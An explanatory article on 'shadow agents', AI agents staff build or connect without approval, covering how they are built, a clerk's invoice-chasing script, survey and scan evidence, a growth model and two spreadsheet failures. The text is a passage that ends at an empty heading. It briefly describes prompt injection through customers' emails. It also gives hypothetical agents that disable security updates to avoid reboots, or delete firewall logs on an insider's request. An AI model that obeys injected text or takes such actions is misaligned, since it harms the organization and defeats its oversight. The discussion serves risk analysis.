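# Shadow agents: AI agents that employees build or run without their organization's approval

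## What a shadow agent is and how an employee builds one

A shadow agent is an AI agent that an employee builds, installs or connects for work without the organization's approval or knowledge. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses actions, such as opening files, sending messages or changing records, and uses tools to carry them out. A shadow agent normally works through the employee's own accounts, so it can access roughly what the employee can. The term is recent. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November that Google had warned in a security forecast of a "shadow agent challenge", in which employees deploy agents on their own and those agents carry company data along paths nobody controls.

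Shadow agents have precedents in shadow IT and end-user computing. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. *Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), instead describes it as unknown assets that an organization uses for business purposes. Unapproved technology is usually also unknown to the organization, but agents are often only one of the two. End-user computing means working applications, such as spreadsheets and small databases, that people who are not professional programmers build. It overlaps with shadow IT, but management approves plenty of it. Shadow AI is any use of AI at work outside the organization's approved arrangements. It includes pasting text into a chatbot as well as using shadow agents, which take actions.

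An organization's inventory is its list of the systems it runs, with an owner and a purpose for each. Discovery means finding systems that are in use but missing from that list. A system is sanctioned when the organization has approved it for the use in question, not merely when staff can open it on their laptops. A safety assurance is the model developer's evidence-based claim that the model is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The developer can make that claim without knowing what tools an employee will later attach to the model.

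### What makes software an agent

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent with a three-part test designed for programs running on Windows laptops. The program must connect to a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine. It must run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it must have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. Brand and size don't matter, so a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines both qualify. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives a shorter definition with the same content, saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

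The program around the model, rather than the model itself, opens files and sends emails. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that this program tells the model which tools exist and how to request one. When the model's output contains a request, the program runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. *You Should Write An Agent*, a tutorial from the hosting company Fly.io, shows how small the step from chatbot to agent is. Its first fifteen lines of Python make a chatbot. It then adds one tool, "ping", which checks whether a machine on the network answers, and a loop to handle requests for it. When asked to describe the connection to Google, the model chose three different addresses to ping, though no one had written code to select them. An agent's maker lets the model decide how to use its tools, so an agent can take steps its maker never specified, while an ordinary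 spreadsheet macro repeats the steps its maker recorded.

A shadow agent can act in the company's systems, whereas an unapproved chatbot only answers the text an employee pastes into it. The chatbot can leak only what the employee pasted, and the company's records don't change until a person changes them. The same chatbot becomes an agent once the employee connects it to a mailbox and lets it send email.

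A malicious insider's tool may contain exactly the same code as a shadow agent; the difference is who uses it. Canale and Soulis distinguish the well-intentioned employee who installs an agent, the builder who writes one, and the evader who hides one, for example by renaming its files or running it inside a virtual machine. They expect well-intentioned employees to account for the most cases. An insider can also do harm without a shadow agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical insider who asks an approved patching agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has permission to delete the logs, does so.

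Approved agents can go wrong without an insider's involvement. The same guidance describes an agent tasked with keeping a system running that disables security updates because they cause reboots. If the agent is approved, the inventory names its owner and an administrator knows where to switch it off. A shadow agent could also disable updates, but someone would have to find it before switching it off.

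### Four routes to an agent

An employee can build an agent by writing a short script, or having a chatbot write one, that calls a model through the provider's API, the interface that providers offer to other software. The script needs an API key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request and that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it. Willison says a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code, and *How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025) builds a working code-editing agent in under 400, most of them boilerplate. The resulting home-made agent exists only as a script or configuration, with no product name, installer or publisher.

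An employee can install a **desktop or coding agent** such as Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Canale and Soulis note that these products are spreading from developers to analysts, marketers and managers. Employees often extend them with MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent tools or data, such as access to a folder or a customer database. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The protocol's documentation warns that a local file server runs with the user's account permissions and can do any file operation the user could do by hand. Products do add some safeguards, such as asking for permission, which a home-made script has only if its author includes them. In the documentation's example, MCP servers in the Claude desktop app need the user's explicit permission for each action.

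An employee can build an agent without writing code by using a low-code builder inside an approved office suite. In a tool such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the employee describes the job in plain language, picks data sources and actions from a menu, and publishes the agent. The agent runs in the vendor's cloud, inside the organization's own account. Depending on its settings, it acts with the access rights of either the person using it or the person who made it. If it uses its maker's rights, a colleague can use it to get at records that the colleague's own login doesn't give access to. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists it among the main privilege risks of agents.

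One kind of shadow agent is **an outside service with an OAuth grant**. An employee signs up for an AI assistant that sorts email, for example, and the service sends them to the office suite's own login page. The page lists the access requested (read mail, send mail, see all files) and shows a button to allow it. Clicking the button gives an OAuth grant, which lets the service act on the employee's account without their password. The office suite then issues the service a token, a credential it can use from its own servers even when the employee's laptop is closed. This access typically lasts until the token expires or somebody revokes the grant. Administrators can restrict which grants staff may give, but without such restrictions an employee can connect the service without anyone else's approval.

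### An accounts clerk's agent, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk spends every Monday morning chasing late payers. The clerk opens a shared folder of invoices, checks each one against a spreadsheet of payments received, and writes to the customers who are more than thirty days late. One weekend the clerk gets a chatbot to write a script for the job and buys an API key with a personal credit card. The script gives the model tools to list the files in the invoice folder, read an invoice, look up a payment, and send an email through the mail program, where the clerk is already signed in. The script runs for the first time on a Monday in November.

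1. The script sends the model the clerk's instruction, to remind every customer who is more than thirty days late, together with the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a request to list the folder. The script does so and returns 140 file names.
3. The model requests invoice 2217. The script returns the text: a joinery firm, £1,840, due on 3 October.
4. The model requests a payment lookup for 2217. The script finds none.
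5. The model outputs a request to send an email, with the firm's address and a polite reminder. The script sends it. Nobody reads it first.
6. The loop continues through the other invoices and stops when the model's output contains no further request.

**Permissions.** The clerk did not have to ask anyone for access, because the script runs under the clerk's login. That login can open the whole finance drive, including payroll, and send email to anyone from the clerk's mailbox. The agent can reach much less, because the model can request only the four tools and the script fixes the folder. Only the clerk's code enforces these limits. If the clerk replaces the four tools with a single tool that runs any command, which is shorter to write and handles more situations, the model can trigger anything the login allows, including installing programs and scheduling more scripts. Borah (2026) argues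 in *Shadow AI Agents* that an agent's real permissions often exceed what the employee realizes. Borah works for a company that sells agent security, but the clerk's access to the whole finance drive shows how easily this could happen.

Outsiders can also gain access through the agent. If the clerk adds a fifth tool that reads customers' replies, anyone who can email the clerk can send text to the model. That could lead to prompt injection, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes as an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In September 2026, the NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

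**Records.** The mail server logs forty messages from the clerk's account shortly after eight. If someone has turned on auditing, the file server logs that the clerk opened 140 invoices. Network traffic shows an encrypted connection to a model provider. All of this looks like a clerk working quickly. The provider's usage record is under the clerk's private account, which the employer cannot see. If the joinery firm complains that it had already paid on Friday, there is no record of why the agent wrote to it unless the clerk's script saved its exchanges with the model.

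An approved agent can leave a far fuller record. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a session record for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, that holds prompts, responses, tool calls, timestamps and a verified user identity. But approval alone does not produce an audit trail. Anthropic offers the Cowork transcripts only on its Enterprise plan, and its separate stream of monitoring events sends nothing until an administrator configures a destination, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

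If the clerk moves to purchasing and the login still works, the script keeps sending reminders every Monday under the name of someone who no longer works in accounts. If an administrator removes the clerk's access to the finance drive, the script fails and the reminders stop. The new clerk has never heard of the script and may not notice that the reminders have stopped until cash runs short.

If the clerk leaves the company, IT will probably disable the login and wipe the laptop, which stops the agent. The clerk's private account with the provider remains, as does any invoice text the provider has kept. If the clerk copied the script to a successor's laptop before leaving, the agent runs there with the successor's permissions and charges the former employee's credit card.

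An agent made with the office suite's builder can keep running in the cloud after the employee who built it leaves, as long as its connections still work. If an outside service has access through an OAuth grant, disabling the employee's account normally cuts off new access, but the service still has any data it already copied. Moving to another job within the organization doesn't cut off any agent's access.

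### Hard cases

**An approved tool on unassessed data.** A firm approves a coding agent for its source code, and a developer points it at a folder of personnel files. The approval does not cover those files under the definition of "sanctioned" above, so this is shadow AI. Whether it is also a shadow agent depends on what the developer did. A developer who opens one wrong file with a listed agent has breached policy, but with a known system. If the developer connects the agent to the personnel database through a new MCP server, the inventory no longer describes the resulting system, and it makes sense to count it as a shadow agent even though the product is on the list. The NCSC reasons similarly that a personal phone under a working bring-your-own-device policy is not shadow IT, because the organization keeps some control of its data on the phone.

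A company that buys a chat subscription may later find that it includes an agent the vendor switched on. Cowork is on by default for business customers unless an owner of the organization's account disables it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, though it is off for organizations that have enabled the settings for American health-privacy law. While the feature is unused, it may be missing from the company's inventory, but it is not a shadow agent, because no employee built, installed or connected anything. It becomes one when an employee gives it a folder and a weekly task and nobody has assessed that use. It then fits the definition as well as the clerk's script does, though the employee has a much better excuse because the employer pays for the tool.

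**An unregistered agent on an approved platform** may or may not be a shadow agent, depending on what the organization approved. If its policy lets staff build personal agents within set limits, agents inside those limits are sanctioned, even if the organization has no list of them. If the organization approved only the platform and requires a separate review of each agent, an unreviewed agent is a shadow agent. When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, its product for managing agents, it promised a way to quarantine unsanctioned agents and a registry that would cover agents with a company-issued identity, agents that administrators register and, "soon", shadow agents. Shadow agents on an approved platform are the easiest to discover because the platform's operator already has a record of them. A script on a laptop leaves no such record, and Microsoft describes local agents as able to read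 files and run code without using the cloud services that a company manages.

### Why well-meaning staff do it

The clerk wanted to free up Monday mornings, a motive that fits the NCSC's explanation of shadow IT. The NCSC says shadow IT is rarely malicious and normally starts when staff struggle to finish a task with the tools they have, or when asking for a better tool is slow or impossible. New Zealand's NCSC's *Managing unsanctioned IT* also points to slow approvals. For AI in particular, the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* lists unmet need, time pressure and the curiosity of early adopters. Agents reduce the effort of acting on these motives, because an employee with a weekend and a credit card can now get something that once needed a programmer.

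Some of these employees keep quiet about using AI. The Australian guidance mentions people who think using AI is cheating, or who fear looking lazy or less capable. The NCSC advises against blaming those who come forward, because their colleagues will then hide their own workarounds and the organization will know even less about them.

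## How many shadow agents there are

There is no reliable count of shadow agents. Researchers and security companies have found high numbers of related things, such as employees who break their employer's AI rules and developers' machines with agent tools on them. But when Australian researchers interviewed managers at 27 infrastructure operators about unapproved AI, no manager reported a shadow agent. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies counted different things in different groups of people.

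### Surveys of employees and managers

The largest survey, a 2025 global study of 48,000 people by Gillespie and colleagues, covers AI use in general. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published it, and Canale and Soulis cite it. It found that 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, and that free public tools (70%) were more common than employer-provided tools (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use.

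People tend to underreport their own rule-breaking, so the true rate of shadow AI use may be higher than 44%. The rate for shadow agents is surely far lower, because the 44% includes people who only used a chatbot. The 61% is a reason to doubt every study that relies on managers, who will often not know what their staff do with AI.

The newest survey about agents comes from Veeam, which sells backup and data-protection software. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports the survey's results for organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Respondents at 67% of the organizations said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. The figure for Germany was 79%. Across the region, 70% said automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight.

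An "autonomous AI workflow" could be a script like the accounts clerk's, or an automation that someone switched on in an approved office suite and that IT knows about but doesn't "fully" track. The 67% is a share of organizations, so a bank with one such workflow counts the same as a bank with a thousand. Respondents who say that IT can't track these workflows are also partly guessing how many there are.

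### IBM's breach figures

Articles about shadow AI often say that it adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach, a figure from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored, analyzed and published the research.

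In IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 20% of organizations said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure. The 20% figure can't be applied to organizations in general, because every organization in the sample had suffered a breach. It also doesn't isolate agents, since the report describes shadow AI as unapproved internet-based AI tools that workers download or use. Many organizations may also have missed incidents, since only 37% had policies for governing AI and only 34% of those regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, or about one in eight overall.

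IBM got the $670,000 by comparing the average cost of a breach at organizations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million). This is a correlation, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways. A company where staff install whatever they like may also have poor access controls and little idea where its customer data is. A bigger company may have both more unapproved AI and more customers to notify after a breach. IBM says that its sample was not statistical, that its analysis left out organizational characteristics, and that nobody can determine how far the missing variables explain the results.

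Other numbers in the report make it harder to believe that shadow AI caused the whole difference. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only about $200,000 above the overall average of $4.44 million. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI paid more, an average of $4.74 million per breach across all their breaches. If shadow AI accounted for the extra cost, the breaches involving it should have been the most expensive. Organizations with complex security systems also paid about $740,000 more per breach than those with simpler ones, and many of them may well be the same organizations that had a lot of shadow AI.

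The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers 602 organizations and breaches up to February 2026, and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that the figure for incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, $400,000 more than the overall average. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of incidents, but IBM's 2025 question was whether each organization had experienced one, so the two percentages are comparable only if the question stayed the same.

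Emerging Europe notes that Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the doubling was not measured in the same set of companies. More auditing probably doesn't explain the increase, since the share of organizations reporting regular audits for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. A real rise in unapproved AI use seems the most likely explanation, though the study can't show how much of it came from agents.

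### Scans of devices

A scan doesn't depend on what employees admit or managers notice. *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), by the security company Snyk, reports the largest scan of developers' machines. The scan found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of developer environments and two or more AI coding environments in 43%. One in seven developers with MCP servers had at least one security finding.

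An MCP server is not an agent, but it has little use without an agent or chat program to connect to it, so the scan is good evidence that agent tools are common among developers. It is weaker evidence about shadow agents, because employers may have approved the servers. Canale and Soulis quote Snyk as saying the servers were installed "outside the centralized inventory", but that could happen if, for example, an employer gave every developer a coding agent without listing the add-ons.

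Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* describes the data as anonymized telemetry, meaning automatic reports from software on the machines. The sample is also biased, because companies that let a security vendor scan for agent tools are probably more likely than others to have some. Snyk also used the results to launch a product that controls such tools. According to the launch announcement, the headline finding that nearly a quarter of developers had a "skill", an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a task, came from a separate analysis of the product's early customers.

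In August, Snyk (2026) reported that most security programs see only about a third of their organization's real AI footprint. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that, in more than 3,000 enterprise accounts, the AI footprint Snyk detected was about three times as large as a list of models alone would suggest, because it also included agents, MCP servers, datasets and other components. A security team that listed every model and nothing else would therefore see about a third of the components. The figure compares models with all components and doesn't measure how many systems are unknown to the organization, although Canale and Soulis cite it as evidence that organizations fail to find most of their unapproved tools.

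Reco, another security company, counted unapproved AI tools. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that 80% of the AI tools in Reco's data ran without IT oversight, and that small companies averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, or about 21 for a firm of 50. But an AI tool, such as a meeting transcriber, may not be able to act on anything, so Reco's figures don't measure the number of agents either.

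### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 people at 27 organizations that run communications, energy or water services. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, conducted the interviews between December 2025 and April 2026. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what unapproved AI the organization had seen or suspected, what risks it posed, and what the organization was doing about it.

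Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organizations reported shadow AI. One estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. Staff mostly used it to draft and summarize documents, look up regulations and get help with code. Incidents usually involved someone uploading company material to a public chatbot, and the interviewees described the consequences as minor. Nobody reported a shadow agent. One interviewee described the shadow AI as "just chat", and another had seen no sign of agent platforms.

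Other parts of the interviews give reason to doubt that the managers would have known. One interviewee described employees building their own retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a model answers questions using a collection of documents. The organization found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Elsewhere, administrators with unrestricted installation rights deployed tools without seeking approval, and developers installed tools or started up models before asking. An employee whose agent does one private chore has no reason to share it, so an organization that learns about new tools when employees share them may never hear of that agent.

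Also, 18 of the 32 interviewees were executives or senior managers, and only three worked in IT architecture, IT operations or security. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports from senior staff give a partial view and may miss what front-line employees do. Some of the organizations had also switched off agent features in approved tools, which may have reduced the actual number of shadow agents.

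Interviewees mostly blamed ordinary work pressure for unapproved AI use, as the government guidance on shadow IT does. They also pointed to causes higher up in their organizations. Enthusiastic executives made experimenting seem permitted before there were any rules. Some internal databases dated from the 1980s, which made public AI tools look better. Regulated utilities plan their spending four or five years ahead, so staff bought their own subscriptions while they waited for an approved tool. Vendors added to the confusion by turning on AI features in already approved software.

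Only a few organizations tried to block all unapproved AI tools. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, was the only one that all of them blocked, on government advice. Most preferred to monitor use and talk to staff. One had over 1,300 alerts from its data-loss prevention software in a month. Interviewees argued that a ban would push employees onto personal phones, where the employer can't see what they do, and that anyone can photograph a screen. Approved alternatives reduced unapproved use but didn't end it.

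Only one organization reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking public tools early. It is unclear from the interviews whether the block worked or staff moved to using AI on their phones, as interviewees elsewhere predicted, where managers could no longer see it.

### Why the results disagree

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees worldwide | Admits breaking the employer's AI policy | 44% |
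| Veeam survey, in Gibson | Organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Says employees create AI workflows that IT can't fully track | 67% |
| IBM's 2026 study, in Emerging Europe | 602 breached organizations | Incident involving shadow AI | 43% |
| Snyk | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | Has an MCP server | 50.8% |
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | 27 Australian infrastructure operators | Interviewee reports shadow AI | 26 of 27 |
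| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | The same 27 operators | Interviewee reports a shadow agent | 0 of 27 |

The estimates disagree partly because some include chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues and IBM counted every kind of unapproved AI use, so their figures combine chatbots with any agents. The distinction matters a lot, because in the Australian interviews the same people reported shadow AI almost everywhere but no shadow agents.

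Snyk's result is compatible with the interviews if developers are a small share of the staff. Suppose a water company has 1,000 employees, including 30 developers. At Snyk's rate, about 15 developers would have an MCP server, or 1.5% of the staff. Even if all 15 used theirs without approval, a senior manager could easily have heard of none of the servers.

The Veeam survey is harder to reconcile with the interviews, because both relied on people who speak for their organizations. Chance alone can't explain the gap between 67% and zero. If the 27 operators had been a random sample, finding none would suggest that at most about one organization in ten had managers who knew of a shadow agent. But the sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through professional networks in three heavily regulated sectors. Timing may also matter, since the last interviews took place five months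 before Veeam's results appeared, and agents were spreading quickly.

The wording probably matters most. Veeam's phrase covers almost any automation that uses AI and that IT can't fully track. Some of the Australian interviewees were thinking of larger systems, and one said that nobody was secretly building "giant LLMs". Someone who pictured an agent that way might not have thought of a clerk's short script.

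Security vendors also gain from alarming numbers, and their customers are companies that already worry about the problem. Managers at a regulated utility have reasons to play it down. The evidence suggests that by mid-2026 agent tools were common on developers' machines and often missing from inventories, but nobody had measured how common shadow agents were among other employees.

### A model of how the number could grow

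Canale and Soulis set out a simple model of what would make the number grow. It tracks unapproved "artifacts", meaning the scripts, automations, MCP servers and other things that employees and their agents create. Some artifacts are agents and some are not. The number in one month determines the number in the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
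- A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent that month.
- ρ (rho) is the number of artifacts that each of those employees creates per month.
- δ (delta) is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, either because the organization finds and retires them or because people abandon them.
- φ (phi) is the share of artifacts that are agentic, meaning that they can create further artifacts themselves.
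- σ (sigma) is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month without a person's involvement.

Ordinary shadow IT has no σφ term because tools such as spreadsheets don't create more tools. The total levels off once everyone who wants unapproved tools has them and old tools disappear as fast as new ones arrive. With agents, whether the total levels off depends on whether σφ is larger than δ.

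Suppose a company has 1,000 artifacts and 1,000 employees, all of whom use unapproved agents. In the first month, 50 artifacts disappear (δ = 0.05), the agentic ones create 100 (σφ = 0.10), and the employees create 500 (ρ = 0.5), which leaves 1,550. A σφ of 0.10 could mean that a fifth of the artifacts are agentic and each creates a new one every two months. Even if the employees created nothing, the stock would grow by 5% a month and double in about 14 months.

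If the company gets better at finding and retiring artifacts, so that δ rises to 0.15, the stock settles at ρ/(δ − σφ) = 0.5/0.05 = 10 artifacts per employee instead of growing without limit. The company then has 10,000 artifacts. Each month 1,500 disappear, the agentic ones create 1,000 and employees create 500, so the total stays the same. If a fifth of the artifacts are agentic, there are two agents per employee. Canale and Soulis point out that 10 artifacts per employee is still ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT in their example, so retiring artifacts would not be enough to return to that level.

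The model's values are illustrative, not estimated from data. The model also leaves out limits that a real company would reach, such as the computing budget, employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating. It can't predict growth, but it shows what someone would have to measure to predict it.

Nobody has measured σ, the rate at which agents create agents and other artifacts by themselves, and the size of the stock is very sensitive to it. With δ at 0.05 and ρ at 0.5, the stock settles at 10 per employee if agentic artifacts create nothing. It settles at 50 if σφ is 0.04, and keeps growing if σφ is 0.06.

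The closest available data are about how agents use their tools. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 MCP tools in which tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in little more than a year. So agents are acting more, but actions such as sending emails don't create more agents. To measure σ, an organization would have to find its unapproved artifacts and determine which ones an agent had created without being asked.

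## Two spreadsheet failures: JPMorgan in 2012 and Public Health England in 2020

Organizations ran important work on makeshift software, usually spreadsheets, long before agents existed. Two unusually well-documented failures involved a risk model at the bank JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and the file transfer that fed England's Covid-19 contact tracing in 2020. Management knew about both tools, so neither was shadow IT, but the failures show in detail how an improvised tool can go wrong once other people depend on it.

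### JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London team also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The team's portfolio of these contracts lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

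The bank's own Management Task Force reported on the episode in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The bank's report is the weaker source on who was to blame. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called it an inside job and noted that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. The report did criticize him mildly, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as quoted in the trade magazine CFO.

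The task force did have access to the spreadsheets, though, and its report is the main source on their errors. A bad formula is also less embarrassing for a bank than bad management, which is a reason to check how much of the loss the formula can explain.

The spreadsheets calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under normal market conditions. JPMorgan used a 95% confidence level, so losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in twenty.

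The Senate subcommittee found that in January 2012 the office's high VaR pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. The office believed that the old model overstated its risk, and a replacement built by a mathematician in London was nearly ready. The mathematician reported to a trader, and the trading side wanted a lower number. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email of 23 January, from the task force's appendix, in which the trader told him to keep up the pressure for approval.

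The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to complete by hand, copying data from one and pasting it into another. Working this way makes it easy to paste the wrong day's prices or miss a row, and a pasted number doesn't show where it came from.

The bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve such models, knew about the copying and pasting and called the process "error prone". The office agreed to automate it, and the group still approved the model at the end of January. The office never automated the calculation, and nobody required it to.

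The old model had just put the office's VaR at $132 million. According to the Senate subcommittee, the new one put it at $66 million, which brought the office back within its limit. Such a large drop over a weekend should have caused concern, but staff had told senior managers to expect one, and an internal email that month predicted a cut of 44%.

### Dividing by the sum

The new figures also contained a mistake that the bank found only months later. The model estimated volatility, or how much prices move, partly from relative changes in hazard rates, the default rates that market prices imply. The modeler meant to calculate each change by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

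Suppose a hazard rate rises from 4% to 6%. The average of the two is 5 and their sum is 10:

- Intended formula: (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.40, a change of 40%
- Formula in the spreadsheet: (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.20, a change of 20%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change it calculated this way. A change of 20% is believable, so only someone who read the formula or redid the calculation by hand would have caught the error.

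The formula halved the changes, but that doesn't fully explain why the VaR also halved, from $132 million to $66 million. The two figures came from models with different methods. If the formula had caused the whole drop, correcting it would have made the new model give the same answer as the old one, and the office would have had little reason to want the new model. The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility estimates, but it couldn't say how much this had lowered the VaR because it didn't know when the error had entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument.

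The task force found a second problem that made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. Some contracts traded so rarely that the spreadsheets held the same price for several days in a row, and the model counted days without an update as days with no price change.

In May, Dimon announced losses of about $2 billion, called the model inadequate and said the bank would go back to an older one. The bank restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012). Staff found the formula error when they reviewed the model after the decision to replace it.

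### How much the spreadsheet mattered

The portfolio lost money because traders built up very large positions and the market moved against them. The Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio's face value tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The low VaR contributed indirectly by making that growth easier. Under the old model, the office would have had to cut its positions or ask for a higher limit.

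The office might well have got the higher limit, since senior managers had already granted a temporary increase in January. It also broke its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, according to the subcommittee, and kept trading. Another VaR breach would probably not have stopped it. The traders also overvalued their positions, which hid part of the losses for weeks.

Even a correct VaR would have given little idea of the eventual loss, which was nearly fifty times the restated $129 million. VaR covers a single day and doesn't measure how bad the worst days can get, while the portfolio lost money over many months. The Financial Times described VaR as the maximum possible daily loss, and anyone at the bank who believed this would have felt much safer than they were.

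The spreadsheet was therefore one of several weak controls on the trading, but it is still a good example of approval without follow-up. The reviewers noticed the manual work in the model and identified the right fix. They then approved the model before the fix was made, which removed the strongest reason to make it. Their approval also gave the low number an authority that a trader's private spreadsheet would not have had.

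### Public Health England's missing cases

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive Covid-19 results to Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease. An automated process loaded the results into the public dashboard and passed them to NHS Test and Trace. Staff there contacted infected people, asked who they had been close to, and told those contacts to stay at home.

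The process used XLS, the file format Excel used before 2007. An XLS sheet holds at most 65,536 rows, while newer Excel files hold more than a million. England was reporting around 5,000 new cases a day, but according to the BBC, each case took up so many rows that a file could hold only about 1,400 cases.

Once a file was full, the process left out the remaining cases and kept running. The dashboard still showed plausible numbers. People who had tested positive got their results as normal, according to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), so they had no reason to complain. Their contacts lost out, but didn't know that anyone was supposed to call them.

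Public Health England found the data-loading problem overnight on Friday 2 October. The problem had left 15,841 cases out of the daily figures since 25 September, most of them in the last few days. The agency passed all of these cases to the contact tracers by 1am on Saturday, according to the government's answer to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020). The fix was to split the files into smaller ones, the PA news agency reported in the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*. This kept each file under the row limit, but the process still used Excel.

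According to *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020), reported cases in England averaged 4,853 a day in the week before the discovery. They rose to 10,436 on Saturday and 21,140 on Sunday as the missing cases were added, then averaged 11,814 a day over the following week. Tracers had not reached about 48,000 contacts in time.

### An accident as an experiment

Nobody can observe the infections that a phone call would have prevented, so it is hard to tell how many people caught Covid-19 because of the delay. But the error hit some districts far harder than others, apparently by chance. Fetzer and Graeber therefore treated it as a natural experiment, meaning an event that affects otherwise similar groups differently, much as random assignment would.

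They had no official count of late cases by district, so they worked it out from old versions of the dashboard. For tests taken from 20 to 27 September, they subtracted the number of positives published by 2 October from the final number published in November. Normally, at least 96% of those results would have been out by 2 October. The subtraction gave 7,242 late cases, less than half the official total, because it left out tests from the last few days.

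They then compared 315 districts from early July to the start of November, using a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much cases rose in the harder-hit districts with how much they rose elsewhere over the same period. In simplified form:

y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × Post(t) × M(i) + controls

- y(i,t) is the number of new cases per person in district i on day t.
- a(i) covers everything about a district that stays the same, such as its housing.
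- g(t) covers everything that affects all districts on the same day, such as a national rule.
- Post(t) is 0 before the error and 1 afterwards.
- M(i) is the number of late cases per person in the district.
- b is the number of extra daily cases for each late case, which is what Fetzer and Graeber wanted to know.

The main estimate of b was about 0.6, or about 25 extra infections for each late case over the 42 days studied. That adds up to some 184,000 extra infections. The most cautious estimate was 126,836, or 22.5% of all cases in the period. Estimates of extra deaths ranged from 1,521 to 2,049 across the models, although the simplest model gave 2,433.

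Several checks support the result. Districts hit harder by the error had not been doing worse beforehand. Delayed results from weeks unaffected by the error did not predict later infections. Fetzer and Graeber also paired districts whose epidemics had looked alike, such as Adur on the south coast and Watford near London. Adur had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4. Comparisons within 157 such pairs produced much the same result as the main model.

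Fetzer and Graeber nevertheless advise against taking the size of the effect at face value, because infections spread between districts and don't grow in a straight line. Their 90% confidence interval ran from 13% to 40% of nearly 600,000 infections, or roughly 78,000 to 240,000. In the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), they describe the evidence as close to a randomized trial.

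### Reasons to doubt the estimate

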